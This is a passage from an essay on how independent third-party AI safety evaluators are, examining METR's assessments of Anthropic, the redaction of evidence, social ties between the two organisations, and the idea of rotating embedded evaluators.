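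A client can bury an evaluator's unwelcome opinion, as law firms could with X-ray readings in the black lung programme. A right to publish without the client's approval makes this harder.

Readers can't check the evaluator's reasoning, however. For its assessment of AI research at Anthropic, METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers. METR was allowed to say that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it. Readers still have to trust METR's judgment, so its independence matters more than it would if they could see the evidence.

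In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) doubts METR's independence. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that METR would probably fail the independence rules for accountants, who generally can't audit people they have lived with or dated. Gyges adds that Anthropic can withdraw METR's access, so METR has something to lose even if Anthropic pays it nothing.

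METR has nevertheless published conclusions that Anthropic can't have wanted. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic hadn't adequately supported its claim that the risk from models automating research was very low. In November, METR accepted that the risk of catastrophe was low but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's own threshold for an early warning (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

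These criticisms show that METR isn't simply repeating the company's view, but an allegiance effect could still be making them milder than they should be. Embedding evaluators may increase that danger, because the six staff now work among the people whose safety record they judge. Moore and colleagues tested only a few minutes of small talk, not months in the same office. Anthropic and METR could reduce the risk by rotating the embedded staff and by asking evaluators who have never worked there to review the same evidence. With rotation, though, new evaluators need time to learn where to look.
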